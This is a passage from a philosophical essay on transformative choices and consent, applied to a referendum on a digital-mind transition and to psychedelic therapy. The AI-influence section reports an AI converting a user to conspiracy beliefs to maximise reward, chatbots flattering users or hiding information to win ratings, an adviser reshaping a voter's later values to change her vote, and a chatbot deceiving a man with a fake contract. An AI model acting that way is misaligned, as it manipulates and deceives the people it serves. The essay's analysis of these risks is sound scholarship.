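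Dougherty and colleagues also think Paul's original argument proves too much. Someone who accepts a first date has a small chance of eventually having children with that person. If she could not assign a value to parenthood, she could not calculate the expected utility of the date, or of almost any other decision. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices. She accepts that testimony can be enough in a case like the Mystery Closet, but thinks that transformative choices often pose a special problem because people vary widely in how they value the experience. Dougherty and colleagues agree that evidence can be too sparse or messy to use, but they see this as a familiar problem that isn't specific to new experiences. A voter's evidence would be sparse either way, so it makes little difference to her who is right about the cause.

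Nathaniel Sharadin thinks people need even less information. In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015), he accepts for the sake of argument that what it is like to have a child outweighs everything else. If it does, he argues, prospective parents only need to predict whether the experience will be good or bad overall. They can often do this from facts about the experience and about themselves. For example, a "supertaster", whose taste buds are unusually numerous and sensitive, can predict that she will dislike Vegemite without knowing how it tastes.

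This works well when someone can be nearly certain whether an experience will be good or bad, but it can mislead people who have only rough odds. With the pessimistic credences in the table, the transition has a 60% chance of being better than staying, yet its expected utility is lower because the bad outcome is much worse than the others. A voter who asked only whether the transition would probably be an improvement would vote for it, even though her own credences and utilities favor staying.

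All these sources of evidence are weaker for the transition than for parenthood. A digital mind might be able to tell voters about its own life, but not about being a human who lives among digital minds. A voter's own similar experiences are probably the best evidence available. She may know what it is like to live on money she didn't earn, or in a city where she doesn't speak the language, but she can't tell how closely either experience resembles life after the transition.

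### Whether relying on evidence is inauthentic

Paul also objects that people who choose by testimony or social science stop deciding for themselves and hand their future over to "Big Data or Big Morality". Her example is Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, but stays childless because studies predict that she would be better off without one. Paul finds this bizarre and thinks Sally gives up her autonomy.

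Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, sees nothing bizarre about using evidence from other people's lives to make such a choice. If Sally wants a child because she expects to be happy, and she learns that she probably won't be, changing her mind is a sensible way to pursue what she wants. It would be strange if she had no view of her own and stayed childless just because a social scientist told her to. Pettigrew similarly argues that a person may feel alienated from her choice if she follows her social group's morality and ignores her own values, but that when she studies other people's experiences to predict her own reactions, she is trying to find out about herself.

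Someone may also realise that she cannot imagine an outcome accurately and deliberately rely on scientific findings about it instead, which Paul calls reflective replacement. Whether this makes her choice less authentic depends on what authenticity requires. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish between imagining oneself in an outcome and aiming to satisfy one's own desires, and they think only the second is relevant to authenticity. That seems right. The saxophonist would still be making his own decision if he asked fifty people who had gained their sight as adults whether they were glad of it, then chose based on what he wants from life.

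The evidence would have to exist, however, and voters would have only the adviser's forecasts to put where their imagination had failed.

Bykvist also questions whether people need first-hand knowledge. If an experience has subjective value for someone because she cares about what it is like, she only needs to know whether she will care for it. To judge life as a vampire, she could ask how likely she is to enjoy it, even if she can't picture it. He notes that Paul herself has doubts in her Afterword, where she suggests that only some features of an experience may affect its value. Someone who has known sleepless nights and devotion to a vulnerable person may already be familiar with the features of parenthood that matter most. Bykvist thinks the deeper problem is that such choices can change people's values, and better evidence about the experience might not solve that problem.

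### Choosing for the sake of discovery

In her book, Paul suggests that people can sometimes choose transformative outcomes rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the outcome is like, rather than whether it would be good. A person can decide whether she wants to discover what life as a vampire is like, however it turns out, without imagining that life. The value she places on discovery then lets her compare becoming a vampire with staying human.

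Bykvist's main objection is that many people, himself included, don't care about this kind of discovery, and it would be odd to call them irrational. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems* raises the opposite worry, that people who do value discovery can choose rationally without reframing their choice.

A curious voter could approve the transition for Paul's reason. She might think that no other generation has had the chance to discover something so extraordinary, and that she would regret missing it. If she understood that the result might be terrible, she would not be confused about what she was choosing.

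Her discovery would be limited, though. A person who becomes a vampire learns what it is like to be one, but a human who lived through the transition would learn what it is like to live alongside digital minds and might never learn what it is like to be one. She would also be helping to impose the transition on her neighbours and everyone born later, including people who are not curious, whereas the saxophonist takes a chance with his own eyes. Her curiosity may explain why she said yes, but it would not give those people a reason to accept the result.

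### How much of the transition is experiential

Paul's argument is about what it is like to live through an outcome, and she sets aside moral reasons. Bykvist points out that Paul allows that someone can rationally refuse to become a vampire because they think it would be wrong. A voter might similarly oppose the transition because she thinks humans should not give up control of their future. Another might support it because she thinks it is good to create as many happy lives as possible. Both would need to know many facts about the plan, but they would not have to imagine living under it.

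The economic terms are also fairly easy to describe. Voters could learn what the human share would buy and what a court would do if somebody tried to take it. Many people already know how it feels to belong to a group that always loses elections. These outcomes may be hard to predict, but people can imagine them in advance, whereas Mary could not imagine red before she saw it.

Nobody has spent a lifetime among minds that are permanently beyond human understanding. A child among adults has a little of this experience, but expects to grow up and understand them. A voter can picture parts of such a life, such as following news that makes no sense to her or talking to someone who always knows what she will say next, but these scenes may be as poor a guide to it as babysitting is to parenthood.

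How much this matters depends on the plan. If humans lived in their own towns, ran their own schools and seldom met a digital mind, voters might find most of their future daily lives easy to imagine. If digital minds ran the courts and markets and took part in every family's life, the unfamiliar part could easily outweigh the rest, as Paul thinks the experience of having one's own child can. Designers could therefore make the transition easier to judge by keeping more of human life as it is, though they might have to give up some of the transition's benefits.

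The difficulty of judging a transition in advance also depends on the voter. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) argue that people cannot make well-evidenced predictions about an outcome's value when their own experience is a relevant part of it. A ninety-year-old woman might live through too little of the transition for her own experience to matter much. She would be thinking mainly of her grandchildren, and perhaps of digital minds.

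The digital minds would have most of the experiences the plan would create. A voter who cared how good those minds' lives were would have to judge from the outside, as people do with the dog on the beach. But the dog's behaviour is good evidence partly because nobody designed it to impress an audience, whereas engineers could build a digital mind that acted delighted whether or not it felt anything.

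### Outcomes nobody can list

Pettigrew's method is easiest to apply when people can list what might happen. The voter in the example considered three possible values, but the transition might have effects she has never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, respond to Paul by considering this kind of ignorance. "Awareness growth" happens when someone recognises possibilities she had not thought of before. A person who expects this to happen, unlike someone waiting for a coin to land, does not have a complete list of the possible results.

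The voter could handle this by adding a catch-all possibility to her list, "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives it a credence of 0.1 and shrinks her optimistic credences in proportion. The possibilities she can list then contribute 51.3 to the expected utility of the transition, and the transition is still better than staying as long as the unlisted outcomes are worth more than −13 on average. If she gives the catch-all a credence of 0.2, the listed possibilities contribute only 45.6, and the unlisted ones must be worth more than 22 on average.

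The voter would need some idea of how likely and how good the unlisted outcomes are. Pettigrew could reply that even an outcome nobody has conceived of would have some utility, and that she can spread her credences over all the possible utilities. This makes the calculation possible, but it gives her no reason to choose one spread over another. In ordinary life, people can learn from earlier surprises. Someone who has moved abroad twice may have found that most of the things she failed to foresee were minor, and expect the same of a third move. Nobody has such a record for a transition to a world of digital minds.

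Keeping present arrangements would also bring surprises, some perhaps disastrous, so a careful voter would add a catch-all for outcomes no one has imagined to that option too. But under present arrangements, people could often change course if something unforeseen went wrong.

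## Outcomes that change the values used to judge them

Suppose the adviser could show a voter exactly what her life would be like after the transition. She might still not know how to vote, because living through the transition would change her values enough to reverse her preference. Today she cares a great deal about human self-government, and she scores the transition at 20 and staying with present arrangements at 60. She learns that after twenty years among digital minds, she would care little about who governs and a lot about the friendships and art that those minds make possible. She would then score the transition at 90 and staying at 30.

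Paul calls experiences like this personally transformative, because they change a person's core values or preferences. Some changes of preference cause no trouble. Someone who expects to prefer savoury food to sweet when she is older can say that she will still want what she has always wanted, which is food she enjoys. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses a reply of this general kind, the "Unchanging Utility Solution". It would help a voter who only wants to enjoy her life, but this voter does not value self-government for the enjoyment it brings her, and by her present values, no longer caring about it would be part of the loss.

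### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices before Paul did. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Taking one of two identical cans from a supermarket shelf is a very small decision. Very big decisions include what she calls opting. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) explains that a person opts when she knowingly makes a choice that will transform her and that she cannot undo, and the option she rejected continues to cast "a lingering shadow".

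Ullmann-Margalit questions whether anyone can assess if such a choice is rational. The person who chooses and the person who lives with the result judge by different standards, and it is unclear whose standards should count. She calls opting "a gamble on one's future self" (quoted in Ben-Menahem). She also argues that people cannot justify their most basic values, because any reason they gave would already depend on those values.

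Ben-Menahem rejects the second argument. She says that people's values are not arranged like the axioms of geometry, and that people can revise them much as scientists revise a theory, when they notice that those values lead to unacceptable results. This seems a better description of how people change their minds. But revising values this way works best when people can try out a value, see where it leads and back out, and the transition would not let them back out.

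A life can also change direction through converting or drifting, without opting. In converting, someone acquires new values without seeing herself as choosing between real alternatives. Religious conversion is the best-known kind, but Ullmann-Margalit also includes people who joined or left the Communist movement, and she quotes William James on changes that come from love, ambition or patriotic devotion. In drifting, someone takes one small step after another without noticing that she is becoming a different person.

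Ullmann-Margalit limits her discussion to individuals, but her distinction between opting and drifting seems to apply to societies too. A referendum on the transition looks like opting, because it puts the choice openly to voters. A country could also drift into the transition by letting AI systems settle small claims, then hear appeals, then draft laws. People would have authorised each step but not the transition as a whole, and a later vote on it would merely confirm how they already lived.

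Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems can lead people to convert or drift while they believe they are opting. Ji's first example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised his work for months and promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract that did not exist. This is mainly a case of deception, which the guard eventually discovered, but a voter whose values had changed might have no false belief to discover. Ji also describes converting as coerced, which does not fit Ullmann-Margalit's example of falling in love.

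### Aspiring to new values

Agnes Callard describes a slower way of acquiring values in *Aspiration* (2018). As Ji summarises her account, an aspirant works towards a value she does not yet fully understand. For example, someone who finds opera tedious but suspects she is missing something might buy a season ticket, read the librettos and ask a friend what to listen for. She can't yet give an opera lover's reasons for going, but her effort still makes sense.

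Aspiration eases Ullmann-Margalit's problem because the person does not have to change her values in a single decision. She brings about the change herself, and she can stop. Aspiration can also fail, since some people use the whole season ticket and still find opera tedious.

People could aspire to value life with digital minds by living near a few of them for some years, working with them, and finding out whether the friendships are as good as the adviser predicts. But they would need to do most of this before the vote. Someone who voted for the transition in the vague hope of coming to value it later would have no way to turn back if the new values turned out to be hollow.

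### Weighing present and later values

Pettigrew faced a similar problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. On balance he preferred to remain child-free, but he knew there was a decent chance he would prefer being a parent once he became one. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he summarises the solution from his book of the same name. He treats a person as a group of selves who live at different times and may have different values. The present self decides for the whole group and should give weight to how the other selves value each outcome.

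In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department. Members take turns as head, and each may favour her own projects somewhat but must also consider her colleagues' projects. Past selves can count too, especially if they made sacrifices that benefit the present one. A voter who spent her thirties campaigning for a regional parliament might owe something to her younger self for giving up those years.

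Let w be the weight the voter gives to her present values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let her later values have the remaining weight, 1 − w. If her past selves shared her present values, w can include their weight as well. The combined scores are then:

- Transition: 20w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 70w
- Staying: 60w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 30w

The transition wins if w, the weight on the voter's present values, is below 0.6. At a weight of 0.5, it beats staying by 55 to 45, and at 0.7 it loses by 41 to 51. A voter could therefore give her present values slightly more than half the weight and still conclude that she should vote for the transition, even though it scores far below staying by those values.

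This calculation includes the later self's score for staying, even though she would never exist if the voter stayed. If the voter stays, her values might remain as they are now, and staying would then score 60 whatever the weight. The transition would win only if 90 − 70w were greater than 60, which requires w to be below about 0.43. At a weight of 0.5, the result depends on whether the later self's score for staying is included.

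The calculation also assumes that the two selves use the same scale. In standard decision theory, utilities represent only how a person ranks outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so doubling all of a person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged. But doubling only the later self's scores, to 180 and 60, raises the threshold for w from 0.6 to 0.75, and nothing in the later self's preferences shows which set of numbers is right. Economists have the same problem when they compare two people's utilities. The comparison might be easier within one life, because the later self could remember how much self-government used to matter to her, but the voter has to decide before anyone has that memory.

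Even with a common scale, someone has to choose the weight w. Pettigrew thinks that people owe something like a moral duty to their other selves, but that this duty leaves the exact weights open. That freedom is tolerable when someone is deciding about his own life. In a referendum, however, two voters with the same information and the same values could vote differently because one set w at 0.55 and the other at 0.65, and the result would bind them both. If the government or the adviser set an official weight, that choice would effectively decide the result.

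Giving every year of life equal weight, which might look neutral, makes the voter's present values count for less the longer she lives. If her values took ten years to change and she then lived for forty more, the weight on her present values, w, would be 0.2, and the result would strongly favor the transition. If the transition also extended her life to a thousand years, her present values would count for almost nothing.

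Pettigrew's method is meant to help people choose, and it does not show that anyone has given permission. The voter's later self cannot give permission before the vote. In terms of Jacobs's distinction, the later self's values may help the voter choose well, but only the voter can authorise the plan.

### Approval after the fact

Perhaps a person's later self could give permission for the change. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin describes parents who restrict their children as betting that the children will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this future-oriented consent. A government might similarly override the public's doubts about an AI-driven transition because it correctly predicts that people will be glad of it in twenty years.

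One problem is that this approval would come too late. In Jacobs's appendix case, the patient may thank the surgeon when she wakes up, but he did not have her permission when he operated. If she had objected, he could not have put the appendix back, and people who disapproved of the transition afterwards could not undo it either.

Later approval is even harder to rely on if the change itself produces it. One plan might make people love living among digital minds, while another might ban digital minds and make people love a wholly human world. Both plans would have grateful supporters in twenty years. If gratitude were enough to justify a plan, it would justify both, and a government could justify almost any plan by changing people's values thoroughly enough.

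John Rawls gives a similar example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines a psychological process that converts two people to each other's religious or philosophical beliefs against their wishes. Both eventually hold their new beliefs sincerely, but Rawls thinks it would still be wrong to put them through the process.

In a note to her essay, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy and seemed to approve of the person he had become. She asks who is judging his choice, and on whose behalf, without concluding that he chose rightly.

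People with fewer options can also become satisfied by ceasing to want what they cannot have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to limited options "adaptive preferences". After the transition, humans might stop wanting political power because they had no hope of getting it. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

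Pettigrew defends some adaptive preferences. He considers a successful lawyer who once enjoyed fine food and art galleries. She now has dementia and enjoys colouring in pictures and dancing with other residents of her care home. Someone with few options may pay closer attention to what is good about them, and Pettigrew thinks preferences formed this way can be legitimate, even if people dismiss them as mere adaptation. He thinks some preferences formed under oppression are not legitimate. A voter's later love of gardening might be legitimate for the same reason as the lawyer's pleasures, but it would not show that the voter was better off without a say in how she is governed.

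Defenders of later approval can reply that education and parenthood also cause people to approve of them. A girl who hates her reading lessons may grow up to love books, and she then judges the lessons by values they helped to form. People who were indifferent to children often become devoted to their own. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that societies also deliberately shape people's preferences through moral education and public health campaigns. If approval didn't count whenever the process being judged had helped to cause it, hardly anyone's approval of their own upbringing would count.

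This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses later approval only because of its origin. However, schools also give people the means to criticise their schooling, and some adults do resent it. Some parents regret having children. The gratitude of others is evidence because they could have felt differently, and a transition that guaranteed gratitude would remove that evidence. Children also need someone to shape their values because they start with few settled ones, whereas a government could leave adult voters' considered values alone. Engineers could also design digital minds to be easy to love, while nobody designs babies to win their parents over, though evolution may have had that effect.

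### When an AI system can shape the later values

So far, the adviser has only had to predict the voter's later values. If it could also influence them, it could choose which later self she became. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically.

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under the reward function of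 every θ the person could reach.

In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

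Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system might have when people's values can change. They find that each can lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Five of them are especially relevant to the voter:

| Objective | Values that score the result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock in values she would have outgrown |
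| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being influenced |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping her improve on them |
| ParetoUD | All those she could reach | May allow only inaction |

Final reward comes closest to relying on later approval, and it corresponds roughly to setting w at 0. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot may then get better ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them.

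Initial reward corresponds roughly to setting w at 1, but this setting isn't safe either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial values would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was.

Compromise weights are also open to manipulation. In the worked case, the voter's present values favour staying by 40 points and her later values favour the transition by 60, so the threshold for w is 60 ÷ (40 + 60), or 0.6. If scores run from 0 to 100, an adviser that could shape her later values could lead her to score the transition at 100 and staying at 0, which would raise the threshold to about 0.71. A voter who had settled on a weight of 0.65 would then vote yes instead of no, although neither her present values nor her weight had changed. If the scale had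 no upper limit, the adviser could overcome any weight below 1.

ParetoUD would prevent this. It allows only policies that score at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every reachable set of values. Among those, it rules out any policy if another scores higher under some values and no lower under the rest. If doing nothing means staying, ParetoUD would rule out the transition because it scores lower than staying under the voter's present values. Under those two sets of values, it would still allow a more modest plan that scored 65 by her present values and 50 by her later ones. This is closer to consent than averaging is, because a high score under her later values cannot make up for her present objections.

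The veto may be too strong, though. It also applies to every set of values the AI could give her, including ones she would find repellent. If these sets conflict enough, the AI can do nothing, as in Bob's case. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an adviser that people already consult about everything.

The model also cannot be used to distinguish education from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI's influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If Bob were a boy who hated his first piano lesson and loved the later ones, the same numbers might describe a good teacher. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that everyone's reward functions are known, but knowing more about people's preferences would not determine which influences are legitimate.

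Kanwal and Tran propose that AI developers should govern how preferences change instead of only trying to satisfy them. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, all of which can change through interaction with AI. They argue that AI influence should leave people with coherent values that are well grounded in evidence and that they endorse on reflection, and that manipulation should be limited. These are sensible aims, but the same influence could also produce the endorsement.

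Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. Many voters would probably have uncertain preferences about a world of digital minds. Voting yes might therefore make them more favourable to the transition even if the adviser never tried to change their values, so their approval in a poll a year later would be weak evidence that they had chosen well.

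Letting people decide in advance which changes to accept would help. A voter might let the adviser make her more patient but forbid it to influence her views on self-government. Such limits would give voters some control over decisions that may transform them, which the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi considers vital, according to an article in the New Statesman. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent preferences about such changes only indirectly, because its reward functions cannot explicitly evaluate a change from one set of values to another.

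## Psychedelic treatment as a test case

Patients treated with psychedelic drugs face both of the voter's difficulties. They can't imagine the experience beforehand, and it may change the values by which they judge it. Medical ethicists disagree about whether anyone can give informed consent to this, but they have some data to draw on. The drug they discuss most is psilocybin, which comes from certain mushrooms. In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes it with therapists in the room and talks with them before and afterwards. Many patients feel their sense of self disappear for a while, which researchers call ego dissolution, or feel that they have met God.

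### Fuller disclosure

A psychiatrist can usually tell a patient what she needs to know about an ordinary antidepressant in a few minutes, by describing the common side effects and the rare dangerous ones. Smith and Sisti (2021) argue in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that psilocybin needs a much longer conversation, which they call enhanced consent, because a reasonable patient would want to know that it might change her personality and values. An atheist might regard a new belief in God as a loss. He might also accept that other patients have religious experiences on the drug but assume that he would never take one seriously himself.

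In one suggested consent script for psychedelic treatment, the therapist tells patients that they may become more spiritual, whether or not they consider themselves spiritual now, and that their families may see them as different. The therapist then asks whether any of these changes would be difficult. The therapist also acknowledges that nobody can tell patients exactly what the experience is like.

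Smith and Sisti also want therapists to warn patients about severe anxiety, psychosis and the reliving of past trauma. They cite a survey of 1,993 people who had taken psilocybin, in which 39% ranked their worst trip among the five most challenging experiences of their lives. Three people gave accounts consistent with lasting psychosis. Most respondents had taken the drug recreationally, and the survey was specifically about bad experiences, so it can't show how often patients have such experiences.

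A patient may also change her mind during a session. Suppose she agreed beforehand that a therapist could hold her hand, but refuses once the drug takes effect. Smith and Sisti say that the therapist must not touch her, even if the drug has impaired her capacity to decide. A human who voted for the transition and then came to hate it would have no such protection.

One objection is that so much candour might weaken the treatment, since psilocybin may work partly by making people more open to suggestion. Smith and Sisti reply that patients would want to know this too, so therapists must not hide it. The same reply would apply to an adviser that kept quiet because frankness would spoil the benefits of the transition.

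They also consider the objection that nobody can consent to an experience that words cannot convey. They point out that people consent to marriages, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to fully imagine the results.

Jacobs replies that enhanced disclosure can secure permission but cannot help patients choose by their own values. In his view, the comparison with marriage overlooks the doctor's duty of care towards a vulnerable patient who knows much less. A gambler can freely pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides and win an unspecified surprise if it lands on 1. The choice is hers, but she doesn't know what she is getting into, and medical consent normally requires more understanding than that.

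Jacobs gives an example from a trial of psilocybin for people who wanted to stop smoking. The participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day, had done so for decades, and had tried to quit an average of seven times. Many of those who succeeded said afterwards that quitting was one of the least important effects of the study. They had joined to quit smoking, and the treatment changed how much quitting mattered to them. Jacobs concludes that therapists should still ask permission and be honest about the treatment, but should stop calling the result informed consent. He suggests "reflective commitment" as one replacement.

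### Choosing to leave a bad situation

Daniel Villiger, in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, agrees with Smith and Sisti that patients can give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, but he thinks their comparisons fail. He uses a distinction from the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, who call a transformation cumulative if it results from many events. A new relationship changes people in this way, over months, and they can leave if they dislike where it is going. A single psychedelic session may change someone before she can reconsider. Someone starting a new job can also draw on memories of an old one, but ego dissolution resembles nothing most patients have experienced.

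Villiger does not rely on the comparison with parenthood either, although it is closer because parenthood is irreversible and begins with a single event. Prospective parents have already experienced love and lack of sleep, and doctors have duties to patients that partners do not have to each other. He also takes seriously Paul's doubt about whether people can give valid consent to becoming parents.

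His own answer starts from the patient's present life. The blind saxophonist is attached to the life that surgery might disrupt, but someone with severe depression usually has no such attachment to her illness. She already knows what depression is like, and a change in outlook is part of what she is asking for.

Villiger supports this with the philosopher Rachel McKinnon's analysis of gender transition. The analysis simplifies the decision to four outcomes, in which a person transitions or does not, and ends up happy or unhappy. Many trans people know from experience that they have almost no chance of being happy without transitioning. Transitioning offers at least some chance of happiness, so they have good reason to go ahead even if they can't say how large that chance is. They can see this without imagining their later lives.

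The argument works only if an unhappy outcome would be little or no worse than the present. That isn't guaranteed with psychedelics, so Villiger says patients also need a rough idea of how likely improvement and deterioration are, and how large each would be. With that evidence, they can use reflective replacement instead of imagining the outcome.

### Response rates and harms

Villiger takes his figures from reviews of trials and from the records of two research centres. "Response" usually means a patient's symptom score has at least halved, and "remission" means few or no symptoms remain.

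| What the patient needs to know | Evidence Villiger gives |
|---|---|
| How likely she is to improve | 57% responded in a pooled analysis, and 45–100% in individual studies |
| How large the improvement might be | 45% reached remission in a pooled analysis, and 20–58% in individual studies |
| How likely she is to get worse | Negative symptoms after sessions in 0.9% of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins and 0.9% of 110 at a Swiss laboratory |
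| How bad that might be | A review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drugs |

These results are encouraging, but they come from early research. When he wrote, researchers had published only two phase 2 trials, which are mid-sized tests of whether a treatment works, and the first larger phase 3 trial had begun in January 2023. The 0.9% figures represent about two people at Johns Hopkins and one in Switzerland. Participants can also usually tell whether they received a psychedelic or a placebo, so hope may account for part of the response.

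Jacobs mentions a trial for treatment-resistant depression in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour. He suggests that patients who have heard psychedelics described as a cure for everything may despair when even these don't help. A review that counted only harms directly attributable to the drug might miss this harm, because it would come from disappointment.

A patient would also want to know whether another treatment could help without the risk of changing her values. According to Jacobs, the only published trial that had compared psychedelic therapy with usual treatment found no significant difference in antidepressant effect. If larger trials confirmed this, a depressed patient could escape her present state with a more familiar treatment. Villiger's argument would then be strongest for people who have already tried the alternatives, and he notes that psychedelic therapy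 is often considered only after other treatments have failed.

### Changes in values

Response rates show whether patients became less depressed, but not whether they acquired values they would have rejected beforehand. Evidence about changes in values is thinner. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies that Jacobs cites, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said they had changed for the worse. Asked about their relationships with other people, 25% reported a change for the better and 7% a change for the worse.

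Surveys outside the clinic report change more often, but they also select for people who have changed. *Learning from boundlessness*, a survey of 90 people who had used psychedelics, found that 72% reported a shift in their worldview or their spiritual or religious beliefs. It also asked respondents to judge their "psychedelic transformation", which assumed they had been through one, and 64.4% called it positive, 24% mixed and 4% negative.

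Many of these changes were unintended. *Persisting Reductions in Cannabis, Opioid, and Stimulant Misuse After Naturalistic Psychedelic Use* surveyed 444 people who had changed their drug use after a psychedelic experience. Only 14% had taken the psychedelic to cut down or quit. The most common explanation for using other drugs less, given by 28%, was that the experience had changed their priorities or values.

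In all three cases, people judged the change after it had happened, and perhaps by the values it had given them. The same is true of the participants in research that Villiger cites. Six to 14 months after their psychedelic experiences, an average of 76% rated those experiences among the most meaningful of their lives. Like any approval after the fact, these ratings are weak evidence for a patient who has to decide by her present values.

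Villiger can reply that a severely depressed patient already wants her outlook to change. He is less confident about smokers, because he reads the smoking trial as a sign that many participants were not suffering deeply from their addiction and did not understand what the treatment would mean for them. He suggests that smokers try treatments with more predictable effects first, though he allows that some could still give informed consent.

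His reading of the trial is questionable. People who have tried to quit seven times and then volunteer for an experimental drug probably mind smoking a good deal. A woman could hate her addiction, give it up, and still decide that making peace with her brother mattered more. But the trial shows that a patient can know exactly what she wants to escape and be badly wrong about what she will find most important afterwards. That could happen to depressed patients too.

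### Whether one session transforms people

The whole dispute might rest on an exaggerated view of how distinctive transformative experiences are. Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, point out that nobody knows exactly what appendicitis is like without having had it, and that a novel or a conversation with a stranger can start a chain of events that changes someone's values. They conclude that transformation is a matter of degree and that Paul's category does not pick out a special class of experiences. If patients had to know what an outcome is like before consenting to it, they could not consent to a life-saving amputation.

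There is no sharp boundary between psychedelic treatment and ordinary medical treatment in how well patients can imagine them beforehand, but the difference in degree can still matter. A patient who remembers an appendix operation can use that memory to roughly imagine a gallbladder operation, but someone facing her first psychedelic session has no similar experience to help her.

But their argument about consent does not depend on the boundary. In their view, informed consent requires neither full understanding nor ideal rationality. Suppose a doctor offers a man a new diabetes drug and tells him everything she knows about it. Neither of them knows that a toxin has contaminated the entire supply. The drug poisons him, but Kious and colleagues hold that his consent was valid and informed, because the doctor did everything she reasonably could to help him choose.

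By this standard, the voter's ignorance would not automatically invalidate her consent to the transition. But the people asking for her consent would have to do everything they reasonably could to help her choose well. If they could first try the plan with a few volunteers and chose not to, they would fail to meet the standard, no matter what they disclosed.

Kious and colleagues also deny that a possible change in values prevents consent. Patients use their present values to judge possible futures, including some in which their values are different. A man who does not care much about his health may want to become someone who does, and choose a treatment for that reason. One of the three authors has no wish to try psychedelics, largely because they like their current values and do not want the changes they expect. Both choices about who to become are intelligible. A voter could make such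 a choice if she knew which changes the transition was likely to cause.

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, take a much stricter view. The usual principle of informed consent rests on the assumption that a patient with the capacity to decide is in a position to weigh up her options, and they argue that this assumption fails when an option is transformative. Villiger replies that a sensible theory of capacity must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time, and that no standard should be so high that even doctors and judges fail it. He thinks the problem lies in the patient's understanding instead. His reply seems right, and it matters even more for the transition, because if the problem were capacity, no human would be fit to vote on the plan or to decide on anyone else's behalf.

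Kious and colleagues complained that researchers had not tested whether psychedelic experiences fit Paul's definition, and McGuire then co-wrote a study that did. *A Transformative Trip?* (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who had attended retreats offering psilocybin or ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. The researchers recruited nine through personal contacts and the rest through flyers that retreat organisations passed on. Twenty people described insights that they seemingly could not have reached without the drugs. Thirteen reported changed values, ten reported changed beliefs, and only one reported no personal change.

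The changes varied greatly in size. One participant, who had drunk alcohol since she was 17, said that psilocybin had made alcohol irrelevant to her. Another gave up her cable television and started playing music. Most did not feel that they had become a fundamentally different person. This fits the view that transformation comes in degrees, and suggests that psychedelics transform many people less than becoming a vampire would.

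The interviewers also asked whether participants had been able to make an informed decision. Twenty-one said they had, including one who had spent four or five years reading about psychedelics. According to Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues, two others did not think they had technically given informed consent. But the participants had sought out a retreat, half had been to more than one, and they answered afterwards. Feeling informed is also weak evidence of being informed, as the studies of clinical trials found.

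Self-reports may exaggerate the changes. *The trip is not the transformation* (Caporuscio, 2026) mentions a study in which friends and relatives of people who had attended ayahuasca retreats did not see the inner transformation that the participants described. But in a double-blind psilocybin study that Kious and colleagues cite, observers from the participants' communities rated lasting changes in the participants' behaviour as positive up to two months later.

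Caporuscio's paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Transient or transformative?*, uses this kind of evidence to defend consent. Caporuscio argues that a patient has an epiphany during the session, suddenly seeing her life in a new way, but that any lasting transformation comes later, through the choices she makes while sober about how to live. Caporuscio compares this to falling in love, which takes a first conversation, a dinner and a decision to call again. If Caporuscio is right, psychedelic therapy is more gradual than Villiger supposes, and the person who signs the form can still decide what to do with the epiphany.

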